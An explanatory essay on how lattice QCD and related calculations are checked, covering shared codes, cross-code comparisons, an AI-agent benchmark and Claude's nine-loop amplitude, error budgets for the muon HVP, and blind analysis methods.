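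Universality also does not help check anything the two groups take from outside their own calculations. If both multiply their results by Lundstrum's conversion factors, their agreement is no evidence that the factors are right.

### Public codes and their common parts

Most groups don't write everything themselves. Chroma is a general-purpose package from the US lattice community, and the MILC collaboration's code is best known for staggered quarks. Martin Lüscher and collaborators wrote openQCD for Wilson quarks. Peter Boyle and colleagues started Grid, a newer package that groups use heavily for domain-wall quarks. QUDA is a library that solves the quark equations on graphics processors.

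These packages are not fully independent. Chroma and MILC can both use QUDA to solve their quark equations, so two groups that name different codes in their papers may have spent most of their computing time running the same solver. All five packages also build on the same few algorithms.

A faulty solver is fairly easy to catch. A solver takes a matrix $D$ and a source $b$ and returns an $x$ that should satisfy $Dx=b$, so the program can multiply $D$ by $x$ and check whether the result is $b$. But if the shared library has the wrong $D$, say because of a misplaced sign in one direction, the multiplication contains the same mistake and the test passes. To catch that mistake, someone has to compare the library's $D$ with a version from another source.

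Sharing configurations makes that comparison easy. In the 2000s, lattice physicists set up the International Lattice Data Grid, which gave the field a common file format and a common way to describe ensembles. An older format stores the average plaquette in the file header, so a new program can recompute that value to confirm that it has read the links in the right order.

### Code comparisons in other fields

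Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, tested how often independent programs disagree when nobody has been comparing them. They studied seismic software, which oil companies use to turn recorded echoes into pictures of rock layers. They compared nine commercial packages that different companies had written in Fortran from the same published algorithms. Each package processed the same data with the same settings.

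The disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code that the data passed through. The differences were too large to be rounding errors. They also weren't random, so averaging the nine outputs would not have removed them. These companies had quality-assurance staff and large test data sets, and Hatton and Roberts considered the seismic industry's software standards better than average. Telling the developers about the obvious flaws reduced the disagreement, which suggests that many of the faults were easy to fix once someone found them.

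Materials scientists got a more encouraging result. They use density-functional theory, an approximate quantum theory of electrons, to calculate the properties of crystals. Lejaeghere and colleagues (2016), in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, compared 15 codes on crystals of 71 elements. Counting the different ways of representing the electrons, they tested 40 methods, all with the same approximation to the theory, known as PBE. For each crystal, a method produced a curve $E(V)$ of energy against volume, and the team measured the gap between the curves of methods A and B over a range of volumes around the minimum:

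$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{1}{V_2-V_1}\int_{V_1}^{V_2}\big[E_A(V)-E_B(V)\big]^2\,dV}$$

Recent methods typically differed by about a thousandth of an electronvolt per atom, comparable to the differences between high-precision experiments. Older methods agreed less well. *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations via reproducible and universal workflows* (Bosoni et al., 2024) extended the comparison to 96 elements with ten crystal structures each. The 960 reference curves came from two codes that treat every electron explicitly, and developers then used the curves to test and improve nine approaches that need less computation.

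The two studies measured different things, so their numbers can't be compared directly. I can't attribute the contrast to benchmarks alone, but materials scientists had a common test that any developer could run, while the seismic companies mostly had their own tests.

Codes can also agree with each other and still differ from experiment. Codes that use the PBE approximation put the width of silicon's repeating cell at about 5.47 ångströms, but the measured value is 5.43. The 0.7% error comes from PBE, which all the codes use, so adding a sixteenth code would not have revealed it.

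### LQCDMaster

*LQCDMASTER* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applied the strictest comparison, new code on the same configurations, to programs written by an AI agent. A physicist describes a measurement in ordinary English, and the agent drafts a plan. A separate critic looks for flaws in the plan, and the physicist can review it before the agent writes and tests a script. The scripts use PyQUDA, a Python interface to QUDA.

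The hard part is usually the contractions. To find a particle's mass, a program creates its quarks at one time, absorbs them at a later time, and measures how fast the signal falls in between. Each quark created has to end up as one of the quarks absorbed, and quarks of the same flavour are interchangeable, so the program must add up every possible pairing. With $n_u$ up, $n_d$ down and $n_s$ strange quarks, there are

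$$n_u!\;n_d!\;n_s!$$

pairings. A proton has two up quarks and one down, which gives 2. A deuteron gives 3! × 3! = 36 and a triton gives 4! × 5! = 2,880. Swapping two identical quarks flips the sign of a term, and a program with one wrong sign still runs and prints a plausible curve. Gao and colleagues therefore didn't let the language model write the contractions. It requests them from a conventional program that lists the pairings by fixed rules.

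The benchmark had 70 tasks on one ensemble, whose grid has about a million points spaced 0.105 fm apart. For each task, the team compared the agent's output with that of a script an expert had written by hand. They ran the benchmark twice, with GPT-5.4 and then DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model. Each cell below gives the number of tasks that matched, the number that differed only by a convention such as an overall sign, and the number that failed.

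| Type of measurement | Tasks | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle created and absorbed at a point | 20 | 20 / 0 / 0 | 16 / 1 / 3 |
| The same with separated quarks | 10 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 2 |
| Products of links around closed loops | 12 | 12 / 0 / 0 | 12 / 0 / 0 |
| Meson struck by a current in flight | 13 | 13 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 5 |
| Baryon struck by a current in flight | 15 | 10 / 1 / 4 | 13 / 1 / 1 |
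| Total | 70 | 63 / 3 / 4 | 56 / 3 / 11 |

A match meant agreement to about one part in $10^{12}$. All of the GPT-5.4 scripts ran without errors, including the four whose results didn't match, and those four had also passed the automated code checks. Only comparison with the expert's numbers revealed that they were wrong. A physicist who trusted any script that ran without errors would have accepted four wrong programs out of 70, all of them among the 15 for baryon measurements.

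An exact check might have caught one of the four failures, a calculation of how a vector current acts on a proton. The time component of that current counts quarks, so at zero momentum transfer the up-quark contribution should be about twice the down-quark one. Another of the failures, a calculation of a baryon with a bottom quark turning into one with a charm quark, has no such simple count.

The two models also failed on different sets of tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only one baryon task wrong, so its scripts must have disagreed with GPT-5.4's on at least three of the four tasks that GPT-5.4 failed. Comparing the models would have revealed these disagreements without an expert reference, though someone would still have had to work out which model was right.

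The expert scripts were not fully independent of the agent's work. They used the same configurations, so comparing results could not reveal errors in them. The agent also relied on instruction files in which experts had set out the field's conventions and common mistakes. If the experts had misunderstood a convention, the agent could have repeated their mistake. The help was clearly necessary, since the general coding agent Claude Code did not produce a working script for any of the 20 simplest tasks without such files and the contraction program.

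A reference code also takes time to write. Gao and colleagues estimate that an expert needs eight hours to program a baryon measurement of this kind, and the agent takes about eleven minutes. If the expert has to write a reference to check the agent's code, the agent no longer saves those eight hours. That is acceptable for a benchmark, but the agent is most useful for measurements that nobody has programmed yet.

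The team tried one of those, a measurement of how quarks share momentum inside a meson, using a diagonal path of links where other groups had used straight ones. They wrote a second PyQUDA script for it, and the two scripts agreed within statistical uncertainties on the same ensemble. This is a much weaker test than the benchmark's, because two correct scripts using the same configurations and sources should agree to within rounding error, and an error smaller than the statistical uncertainty could have gone unnoticed. They describe no second script for the masses of the deuteron, triton and related nuclei, which involve thousands of contractions.

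### A nine-loop amplitude by two routes

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had calculated a scattering amplitude twice, by different methods. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to compute the probability of each outcome of a collision. The calculation was in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills, a relative of QCD with much more symmetry and, in effect, an unlimited number of colours. Physicists use this theory to develop methods. Its simplest nontrivial amplitude involves six gluons, and the previous record for that amplitude was eight loops.

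The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel named the nine-loop amplitude in an August blog post as one of several problems that AI would have to solve to impress people in the field. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, he explains that the problem was attractive because it looked computationally hard but not in need of a new idea. According to 张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, a report in Science and Technology Daily, Anthropic's physicists gave the publicly available model Fable 5.1 a one-sentence description of the problem, then asked only for progress reports every few hours while Claude worked for several days.

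Claude used a method called the bootstrap, which never evaluates a Feynman diagram. It starts from a general expression with unknown coefficients and imposes rules that the answer must obey. As a toy example, take

$$f(x,y)=c_1x^2+c_2xy+c_3y^2$$

and suppose that $f$ must stay the same when $x$ and $y$ trade places, must vanish when $x=y$, and must equal $x^2$ when $y=0$. The first rule gives $c_1=c_3$, the vanishing rule gives $c_2=-2c_1$, and the last gives $c_1=1$, so $f=(x-y)^2$. Finding the coefficients takes some work, but anyone can substitute the answer back into the rules.

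For the real amplitude, physicists encode most of the function in its symbol, a sum of "words" built from a nine-letter alphabet. At nine loops each word has 18 letters, so there are $9^{18}$, or about $1.5\times10^{17}$, possible words. *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory at Six and Seven Loops* (2019), by von Hippel, Lance Dixon of the SLAC laboratory and others, explains how to narrow these down using symmetries, known behaviour in special limits, and restrictions on which letters can be adjacent.

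One of Claude's routes applied rules like these directly to the amplitude. The other started from a different quantity, the three-particle form factor, and converted it using antipodal duality. This duality connects the form factor to the amplitude for a restricted set of momenta, with the words in reverse order. *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) describes it as a conjecture. Physicists had also used the duality to reach eight loops, as Dixon and Li (2026) note in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*.

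The two routes gave the same value for every nonzero coefficient, and there are more than 100,000 of them. The coefficients are exact, so even a small difference would have counted as a disagreement. Unrelated mistakes in the two calculations would almost certainly have caused one somewhere, and a breakdown of the duality at nine loops probably would have too.

Still, one model carried out both routes from the same literature, so a wrong lower-loop result or a misread normalisation could have entered both. Claude's logs would show how much code the routes shared, but von Hippel has not seen them, according to *It Got to My Field*, the follow-up on his blog (4gravitons, 2026).

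张 reports that Dixon independently verified the result and that the files are public. Anthropic contacted Dixon only after Claude had finished, so Dixon had no part in the calculation, though Claude's method was largely Dixon's own. Von Hippel writes in *It Got to My Field* that this challenge happened to be "particularly easy to verify" and advises companies to consult specialists before trying the other challenges.

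Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000, and von Hippel says at least 90% of the computing cost went to running the language model. Anthropic paid von Hippel roughly a journalist's rate for the guest post. Von Hippel did not sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company suggest only light edits.

A human group reached nine loops at almost the same time. *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关* (韩, 2026) describes how Song He and two students at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed a way to use symmetry at every step of the bootstrap. AI helped with tedious parts of imposing the rules and with some automation. Once the programs and inputs were ready, the nine-loop calculation ran in less than half a day and the ten-loop calculation in less than a day. The group did this for two kinds of six-particle amplitude, while Claude did one.

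He's group obtained the symbols and Claude obtained a full function. A symbol leaves out some constants, much as differentiating a function removes any constant added to it. For the amplitude that both calculated, the symbol of Claude's function should match the group's term by term. *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability* (2026) already cites both results. Comparing them would be a stronger test than a third run by Claude, because different people developed the group's algorithm and wrote most of its code. However, the comparison could not test the constants that the symbol omits.

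## The error budget

Checking whether two groups' results agree requires knowing how far off each one might be. Boccaletti and colleagues write their muon result as 715.1(2.5)(2.3)[3.4], in units of $10^{-10}$. The first bracket is the statistical error, the second is the systematic error, which more samples would not remove, and the third is the total. These three numbers come from an error budget, an itemised list of every known source of uncertainty and its size.

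Aoki, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *FLAG Review 2024*, a survey of lattice results by a panel of specialists, combine the items in the usual way:

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}$$

Adding the errors in quadrature is right if they are unrelated, so that they partly cancel. It also makes the largest item matter far more than the others. Items of 4.1, 2.5, 2.3 and 1.4 give a total of 5.5. Halving the smallest lowers the total to 5.4, while halving the largest lowers it to 4.2.

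The muon calculation is a good one to follow through its budget, because one collaboration has done it three times. The quantity is called the hadronic vacuum polarisation, or HVP. A photon acting on the muon can briefly turn into quarks and gluons, which slightly changes the muon's magnetism. On the lattice, physicists compute it as an integral over time:

$$a=\alpha^2\int_0^\infty dt\;K(t\,m_\mu)\,G(t)$$

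Here $G(t)$ measures how strongly the quarks' electric current at one moment is related to the current a time $t$ later, $K$ is a known weight that depends on the muon's mass $m_\mu$, and $\alpha$ is about 1/137. Lattice physicists give both times and distances in femtometres. All HVP values below are in units of $10^{-10}$.

### Statistics

Successive configurations resemble each other, so the statistical error is larger than $\sigma/\sqrt N$. The correct formula is

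$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{N}}$$

where $\tau$, the autocorrelation time, measures how many configurations it takes for the resemblance to fade. Independent configurations have $\tau=\tfrac12$. If $\tau$ were 5, an ensemble of 2,792 configurations would be worth only about 279 independent ones.

Boccaletti and colleagues avoid having to insert a value of $\tau$ by cutting each ensemble into 48 consecutive blocks, each longer than the autocorrelation time. They then repeat the analysis 48 times, leaving out a different block each time, and work out the error from the scatter of the answers $x_i$ around their mean:

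$$\sigma^2=\frac{47}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

For the HVP, the noise in $G(t)$ grows exponentially at large $t$, and averaging over $N$ configurations reduces it only by a factor of $\sqrt N$. In *Leading hadronic contribution to the muon magnetic moment from lattice QCD*, Borsanyi, Fodor and colleagues (2020) reduced the noise further by giving special treatment to the lowest eigenmodes of the quark equations, the few patterns that matter most at long distances. They estimate a roughly tenfold gain in accuracy, which would otherwise have required a hundred times as many configurations.

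### Lattice spacing

Kurt Symanzik worked out which powers of the spacing $a$ to expect in the error from the grid. In most modern versions of the grid equations, the error has no term proportional to $a$, so it starts at $a^2$.

Suppose a group gets 1.080 at a spacing of 0.12 fm and 1.020 at 0.06 fm. If the error is purely $a^2$, halving the spacing cuts it to a quarter, and the answer at zero spacing is

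$$Q(0)=\frac{4\times1.020-1.080}{3}=1.000$$

Now allow an $a^4$ term as well, and let $q$ be its contribution at 0.12 fm. At 0.06 fm it contributes $q/16$, and the same algebra gives

$$Q(0)=1.000+\frac{q}{4}$$

Two values can't determine three unknowns, so every choice of $q$ passes exactly through both points. A third spacing distinguishes between them:

| $a^4$ contribution at 0.12 fm | Value at zero spacing | Value expected at 0.09 fm |
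|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.995 | 1.0477 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.0450 |
| +0.02 | 1.005 | 1.0423 |

The differences in the last column are small, so the new simulation has to be precise. If every point has an error of 0.001, the two-point extrapolation has an error of 0.0014 and the three-point one has an error of 0.003. The three-point error is more trustworthy, because the two-point error is correct only if the $a^4$ term is zero. Even so, a formula with three unknowns can always fit three points exactly, so testing the formula requires a fourth point. Stokes and colleagues describe a rule that a fit must include at least one more spacing than it has coefficients.

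It would be convenient if $a^4$ terms were always small. In one of the fits that Boccaletti and colleagues made to a length scale used in their calculation, the $a^2$ term came to 4.7% of the total at a spacing of 0.1 fm, and the $a^4$ term came to 5.5%. Their general formula for the HVP is

$$A_0+A_2\,a^2\,\alpha_s(a)^\gamma+A_4\,a^4+A_6\,a^6$$

where $\alpha_s(a)$ is the strong coupling at the scale of the grid. Quantum effects modify the $a^2$ term by a power $\gamma$ of this coupling that nobody has yet calculated for their grid equations. The group therefore tries six values from 0 to 2.5 and treats the variation in the answer as part of the error.

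Aoki and colleagues also measure how far the extrapolation reaches by dividing the difference between the results on the finest grid and at zero spacing by the quoted error. In the invented example with the $a^4$ term included, this is 0.020/0.003, or between 6 and 7. Most of the difference between the simulation and the final answer then comes from the formula, and the panel's working groups may enlarge the error of such a result before averaging it.

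### The finite box

The simulated box wraps around, so a particle that leaves through one side comes back through the other. Pions, the lightest hadrons, can travel all the way round and affect the quantity under study. Their contribution falls roughly as $e^{-ML}$, with $M$ the pion's mass and $L$ the length of the box. For a pion of 135 MeV in the main box of 6.27 fm,

$$ML=\frac{135\ \text{MeV}\times6.27\ \text{fm}}{197.3\ \text{MeV fm}}=4.3,\qquad e^{-4.3}\approx0.014$$

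In a box of 10.75 fm the factor is only 0.0006.

The usual advice is to keep $ML$ above 4. Borsanyi and colleagues found that this was not enough for the HVP, which depends much more strongly on the size of the box than a hadron's mass does. An exponential factor of 0.014 suggests a correction of about 10 units, but the actual one is about 18, so the exponential shows how fast the error shrinks but not how large it is.

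They measured most of the correction by simulating the larger box directly. They had the computing power to do this at only one grid spacing, a fairly coarse 0.112 fm, so they reduced the measured effect by 7% to allow for the grid's coarseness and added an uncertainty of the same size. For the small remainder they used chiral perturbation theory, an approximate theory of pions at low energy, which also reproduced the change between the two boxes.

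Finite-volume errors shrink more slowly when a simulation includes electromagnetism. Aoki and colleagues explain that because photons have no mass, their effects fall only as a power of $1/L$, where $L$ is the length of the box. Doubling $L$ would reduce a $1/L^3$ error by a factor of 8, whereas it would square an exponential factor of 0.014, reducing it by a factor of about 70. For some quantities, theorists know the leading terms in $1/L$ exactly and can subtract them.

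### Quark masses and the scale

QCD with four kinds of quark has five free parameters, namely the four quark masses and the coupling. Physicists tune them until five quantities match experiment, so those quantities can no longer be used to test the calculation.

Simulating light quarks takes a lot of computing time, so for a long time groups used quarks that were too heavy and extrapolated down to the real masses with chiral perturbation theory. Boccaletti and colleagues were able to simulate masses scattered closely around the real ones, and they use a straight-line correction for the remaining difference.

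Finding the spacing itself is called scale setting. A computer works with pure numbers, so what it reports for a particle is its mass multiplied by the unknown spacing. The Omega baryon, a particle made of three strange quarks, has a measured mass of 1,672 MeV. If the program reports 0.409 for it, the spacing must be

$$a=\frac{0.409\times197.3\ \text{MeV fm}}{1672\ \text{MeV}}=0.0483\ \text{fm}$$

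Any error in the lattice spacing $a$ carries over into everything else. The HVP has no units, but it depends roughly on the square of the muon's mass in units of the spacing, so a 0.5% error in $a$ becomes an error of about 1% in the result. *Hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon's anomalous magnetic moment* (Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC collaborations, 2019) lists the spacing among the largest items in its error budget, along with statistics and the continuum extrapolation.

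### Electric charge and unequal quarks

Most simulations give the up and down quarks the same mass and no electric charge. Both simplifications change typical results by around 1%, which mattered little until the other errors shrank to that size.

Borsanyi and colleagues calculated how quickly the result changes as the masses move apart and as the charge is switched on, then multiplied by the real mass difference and the real charge. Simulating the real situation directly would have meant generating new configurations for a tiny effect. In the 2024 calculation the four main pieces, +7.1, −4.4, −1.9 and −1.0, almost cancel, and their sum is −0.2 ± 1.4. Leaving the effect out would have changed the answer very little, but nobody could have known that without calculating it.

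### The quenched approximation

Physicists can estimate each of the errors described so far by changing something in the calculation and seeing how much the result changes. For about twenty years, most lattice results also contained an error that could not be estimated this way.

The weight of a gauge configuration $U$ is the product of a gluon part and one determinant for each kind of quark:

$$e^{-S(U)}\;\det D_u(U)\;\det D_d(U)\;\det D_s(U)\cdots$$

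The determinants account for quark loops, the pairs of quarks and antiquarks that briefly appear and vanish. They also make every link depend on every other, and the computers of the 1980s could not compute them on useful grids. The first calculations of hadron masses, in 1981, replaced all the determinants with 1. The quarks inside a proton still moved through the gluon field, but quarks had no effect on the field. Physicists called this the quenched approximation.

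A finer grid or a larger box only made the result for the quenched theory more precise. Measuring the missing effect directly meant including the quark loops, which took more computing power than anyone had. Groups with otherwise careful error budgets therefore either guessed a percentage or wrote that their errors did not include quenching.

At first the approximation looked surprisingly accurate. In 1993 Don Weingarten's group at IBM published eight mass ratios from a long run on a purpose-built computer. All were within 6% of experiment, and the statistical errors were large enough to explain the differences. By 2000 the Japanese CP-PACS collaboration had reduced the statistical errors to between 1% and 3%, and its masses differed systematically from the measured ones by up to 11%. In the full theory, the strange quark's mass must be the same whether it is tuned to the kaon or to the phi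 meson, but the collaboration's value was about a quarter larger with the phi.

Better algorithms and faster computers then made it possible to keep the determinants, first for two light quarks and later for the strange quark too. In 2008 the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal collaboration (BMW) published light hadron masses calculated with up, down and strange quark loops. These masses matched experiment within errors of a few per cent. The muon calculations also include charm loops.

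Some results still have this problem. Aoki and colleagues advise against using results that leave out only strange loops, because of "an uncontrolled systematic error". They don't average these results with the others because they know of no way to estimate the difference in advance, although they have not yet seen a significant difference in the quantities they review. Leaving out charm loops matters less. Theory indicates that the main effect of these loops is to shift the lattice spacing, which scale setting corrects, and that the remaining effect is small for most quantities because the charm quark is heavy.

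### Weighing the fits

A group with six or seven spacings has many reasonable ways of extrapolating to zero. It can include the $a^4$ term or not, drop the coarsest grid or keep it, and so on. Picking one fit would hide the effect of the choice, and a plain average would give bad fits as much say as good ones. BMW gives each fit a weight

$$w=\exp\left[-\tfrac12\left(\chi^2+2n_{\text{par}}-n_{\text{data}}\right)\right]$$

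Here $\chi^2$ is the sum of the squared distances between the fit and the data, measured in error bars, $n_{\text{par}}$ is the number of adjustable parameters, and $n_{\text{data}}$ is the number of data points. The formula is a version of the Akaike information criterion, a standard way of comparing fits. An extra parameter raises the weight only if it lowers $\chi^2$ by more than 2. To raise the weight by dropping a data point, $\chi^2$ has to fall by more than 1, which discourages people from discarding data that fit poorly.

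Take two fits to the same six points:

| | Fit with $a^2$ only | Fit with $a^2$ and $a^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\chi^2$ | 7 | 4 |
| Parameters | 2 | 3 |
| $w$ | $e^{-(7+4-6)/2}=0.082$ | $e^{-(4+6-6)/2}=0.135$ |
| Share of the total weight | 38% | 62% |
| Result at zero spacing | 1.000 ± 0.002 | 1.006 ± 0.004 |

The weighted mean is $0.38\times1.000+0.62\times1.006=1.0037$. Its squared error has two parts. One is the weighted average of the two squared statistical errors:

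$$0.38\times0.002^2+0.62\times0.004^2=0.0034^2$$

The other comes from the disagreement between the fits:

$$0.38\times0.62\times(1.006-1.000)^2=0.0029^2$$

Together they give 1.0037 ± 0.0045. The second part is the error budget's entry for the choice of fit. BMW works out its detailed budgets this way, but for the final result it takes the median of the combined distribution as the value and uses the distribution's width to set the error.

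In 2020 the collaboration combined about 500,000 continuum extrapolations. In 2024 it split the main part of the integral into three time ranges, tried 198 fits in each, and combined them with 256 variations of the other choices. That makes $256\times198^3$, or about two billion combinations.

All two billion fits use the same few ensembles, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The weights measure only how well each fit does relative to the others. If every formula on the list lacks the same term, the results can cluster tightly around a wrong value.

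The error also depends on which fits the group allows. Boccaletti and colleagues reran their new analysis without the finest grid, which left mostly the ensembles from 2020. The error on the light-quark contribution beyond 1 fm was 5.7, larger than the 2020 error of 4.7 on the entire light-quark contribution. The collaboration attributes the increase to a more cautious analysis, which admits $a^6$ terms and drops the coarsest grid.

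### BMW's three budgets

BMW published its first complete HVP result in 2017, the second in 2020 and the third, together with a group of specialists in collider data, in 2024. Borsanyi and colleagues list how the main items changed between the first two:

| Source | 2017 | 2020 | Main reason for the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.5 | 2.3 | Special treatment of the lowest eigenmodes |
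| Finite box | 13.5 | 2.5 | Direct simulation of an 11 fm box |
| Continuum extrapolation | 8.0 | 4.1 | More data on the finest grid, and corrections for staggered quarks |
| Charge and up-down mass difference | 5.1 | 1.4 | Calculation in place of an estimate |

They also reduced the error in the lattice spacing from about one per cent to a few tenths of a per cent. The total error fell from about 19 to 5.5.

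In 2017 the largest error came from the limited size of the box, so finer grids would hardly have helped. Once the larger box had reduced that error, the continuum extrapolation became the largest source. Much of its error came from staggered quarks, which produce several copies of each pion. On a coarse grid most of the copies are too heavy, which distorts $G(t)$ at long times. The collaboration corrected for the distortion with a model of pions, then repeated the correction with a second model. The two results differed by 3.8 units.

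For the 2024 result, BMW added a grid with a spacing of 0.048 fm. The finest spacing had previously been 0.064 fm, so errors proportional to $a^2$ fell by a factor of nearly two. BMW also extrapolated different time ranges separately, which helped because short times have precise data but complicated grid errors, while long times have noisy data. The disagreement between the two pion models dropped to 0.9.

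The group also stopped using the lattice for times beyond 2.8 fm, where the noise and the box effects are worst. It calculated that part, about 4% of the total, from particle-physics measurements that agree with one another in the relevant energy range. This halved the correction for the box and cut its uncertainty from about 2.5 to 0.9, but the result is no longer a pure lattice calculation.

The total error is now 3.4. The statistical part is 2.5, and the largest systematic error comes from scale setting, which was a minor concern in 2020.

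### Errors that were not on the list

An error budget includes only the sources of error that someone thought of. The 2020 calculation and the first version of the 2024 one both took the lattice spacing from the mass of the Omega baryon. A referee then pointed out that states of several particles could contaminate the signal for that mass. The budget had no item for this, and the group could not work out how large the effect was. The group switched to the decay rate of the pion, and the new spacing agreed with the old one. Together, the changes made during peer review, including this one, raised the result by 1.0 and the error by 0.1.

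The sizes of the listed items also depend on theory. Extrapolating in $a^2$ is reasonable because Symanzik's theory predicts that form, and the exponential in $ML$ comes from a theory of particles in a box. Symanzik's theory has no counterpart for the part of the HVP below 0.4 fm, as Boccaletti and colleagues acknowledge. They tried several plausible formulas, some with logarithms of the spacing, and checked that the results matched perturbation theory at the shortest times. The quoted error for this part is only 0.14, but it is less well justified than the errors for longer times.

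### Old error bars and new results

Anyone can test a quoted error by comparing the result with a later, more precise one. If both errors are right and the calculations are independent, the two results will differ by less than their combined error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) about two times in three, and by more than twice that error about one time in twenty.

A limited version of this test can be done now. Without the finest grid, Boccaletti and colleagues get 383.2 ± 5.7 for the light quarks beyond 1 fm, and with it they get 386.1 ± 3.6. For times between 0.4 and 1.0 fm, the value in the same box moves from 206.5 ± 0.9 to about 206.4 ± 0.5. The first value moved by half of its earlier error and the second by about a tenth, so both new values are well within the error bars of the extrapolations from the coarser grids.

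Other groups provide more independent comparisons. *Calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarization contribution* (Blum, Boyle and colleagues, 2018) gave one result from the lattice alone and a much more precise one that used collider data for part of the integral. *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (Alexandrou, Bacchio and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of lattice quark and four lattice spacings. The table compares each result with BMW's 715.1 ± 3.4.

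| Result | Value | Difference from 715.1 | Difference in combined errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, 2017 | 711.1 ± 18.9 | −4.0 | 0.2 |
| Blum and colleagues, lattice only | 715.4 ± 18.7 | +0.3 | less than 0.1 |
| Blum and colleagues, lattice and collider data | 692.5 ± 2.7 | −22.6 | 5.2 |
| Borsanyi and colleagues | 707.5 ± 5.5 | −7.6 | 1.2 |
| Alexandrou and colleagues | 714.9 ± 8.1 | −0.2 | less than 0.1 |

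The two early lattice results pass easily, but with errors of 19, values of 700 or 730 would also have passed. The 2020 result is a stricter test. The 1.2 in the table treats it as independent of the 2024 result, but the two calculations share ensembles and some corrections, so part of their error cancels in the difference. Allowing for this, BMW puts the uncertainty on the change at 5.2 or 4.5, depending on whether the remaining systematic errors are uncorrelated or correlated. The new value is 1.5 to 1.7 standard errors higher. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence that the 2020 error was too small.

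The agreement with Alexandrou and colleagues matters more than the closeness of the results suggests, because they used neither staggered quarks nor BMW's configurations. But they took the correction for charge and unequal quark masses from a community average, so the comparison doesn't test that correction. Their error is also more than twice BMW's, and the results could have agreed just as closely if BMW's true error were 5 instead of 3.4.

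The most precise of the early results is the one clear failure. Its error budget included 0.7 for statistical errors and 2.1 for systematic errors in the collider data, based on the measurements available in 2018. Later measurements disagree with some of those earlier ones by far more than these amounts.

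## Blind analysis

An error budget is reliable only if the physicists would have made the same choices whatever answer came out. That is hard to guarantee when they know what to expect. Suppose the true value is 100, but the published value is 103. A new group's program contains two mistakes, one that adds 8 to the result and one that adds 3, so it first gives 111. The group looks for a mistake, finds the larger one and gets 103. This agrees with the published value, so the group stops looking. Nobody has cheated, but the new result is wrong by 3 and appears to confirm the published value.

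In a blind analysis, the group works with altered data and can't see the real answer until it has made all its analysis choices. If someone had secretly multiplied the data by 0.9, the program would have given 99.9 and then 92.7. People who don't know the factor can't tell whether either number looks right, so they can't use that as a reason to stop looking for mistakes. They have to decide when to stop in some other way, such as by running exact checks. Blinding alone would not find the second mistake.

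Physicists calculating the HVP could have been biased toward the established value from collider data, or toward a larger value that would make theory agree with the muon's measured magnetic moment.

### How BMW hid its result

The BMW collaboration did its 2024 calculation blind, as Boccaletti and colleagues describe:

1. The program that computes the contribution from each time range multiplies it by a random factor. Each range has its own factor.
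2. Two or more teams who don't know the factors each carry out the whole analysis, from the fits to the error estimates. They compare results at every stage and resolve any differences.
3. The collaboration fixes the procedure and writes the paper. According to Stokes and colleagues, the manuscript was almost complete before anyone removed the factors.
4. A script divides out the factors, puts the results into the manuscript and draws the plots, with no human involvement.

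A constant factor $\lambda$ is convenient because it doesn't affect how well a curve fits. If the data are $y_i$ with errors $\sigma_i$, and the fitted values are $f_i$, then

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(\lambda y_i-\lambda f_i)^2}{(\lambda\sigma_i)^2}=\sum_i\frac{(y_i-f_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The teams can compare fits, drop a coarse grid and work out percentage errors exactly as they would with the real data.

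For the same reason, the factor does not hide the relative effect of an analysis choice. If dropping the coarsest grid raises the real result by 1%, it also raises the blinded result by 1%. Someone who wanted a large answer could keep making the choices that raised it without learning the factor. The main protection against this is that a second team has to agree to each choice.

People can also work out a constant blinding factor by accident. Perturbation theory predicts the current correlation $G(t)$ well at very short times, so comparing a blinded short-time result with the prediction would reveal its factor. BMW used a different factor for each time range, so this comparison would not have revealed the others.

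### Blinding several teams

When several teams analyse the same data, each may drift towards the others' answers. RBC/UKQCD, the collaboration behind Blum, Boyle and colleagues (2024), *The long-distance window of the hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2*, dealt with this by giving each of its five teams a different factor. A script generated the factors from the teams' names with a hash function, which turns text into a random-looking number, and nobody looked at them. Four teams did the full analysis. The fifth checked quantities that the factor doesn't change, such as the energies $E_n$ in

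$$G(t)=\sum_n A_n e^{-E_n t}$$

Multiplying $G(t)$ by a constant changes every $A_n$ but no $E_n$.

The teams still needed a way to compare results. *An update of Euclidean windows of the hadronic vacuum polarization* (2023), from the same collaboration, explains how they did this in an earlier calculation. Team X gives its blinded data to team Y, which runs its own analysis on them without changing anything. X then has $\lambda_XQ_X$ and Y has $\lambda_XQ_Y$, so the ratio shows whether the two methods agree without revealing the real answer to either team.

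In 2024 the teams met in pairs and examined each other's methods before removing the relative factor. The collaboration then agreed on a single procedure, ran it, and removed the last factor at a joint meeting on 19 July. By then it had explained the remaining differences between teams. If it had chosen the procedure after that meeting, it could have favoured the team whose result it preferred.

The Mainz group altered the weight $K(t)$ in the HVP integral instead of the data. In *The hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 at long distances* (2024), one author made five modified weights and gave them to two colleagues to analyse. With each weight, the result approached its value at zero lattice spacing along a different curve. The analysts had to find one procedure that worked for all five, so they couldn't tailor it to a single curve. The group then looked up the factors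 that put four of the results on the same scale as the fifth. It looked up the last factor only after finding that the five agreed at zero spacing. This blinding method tests the extrapolation as well as hiding the answer.

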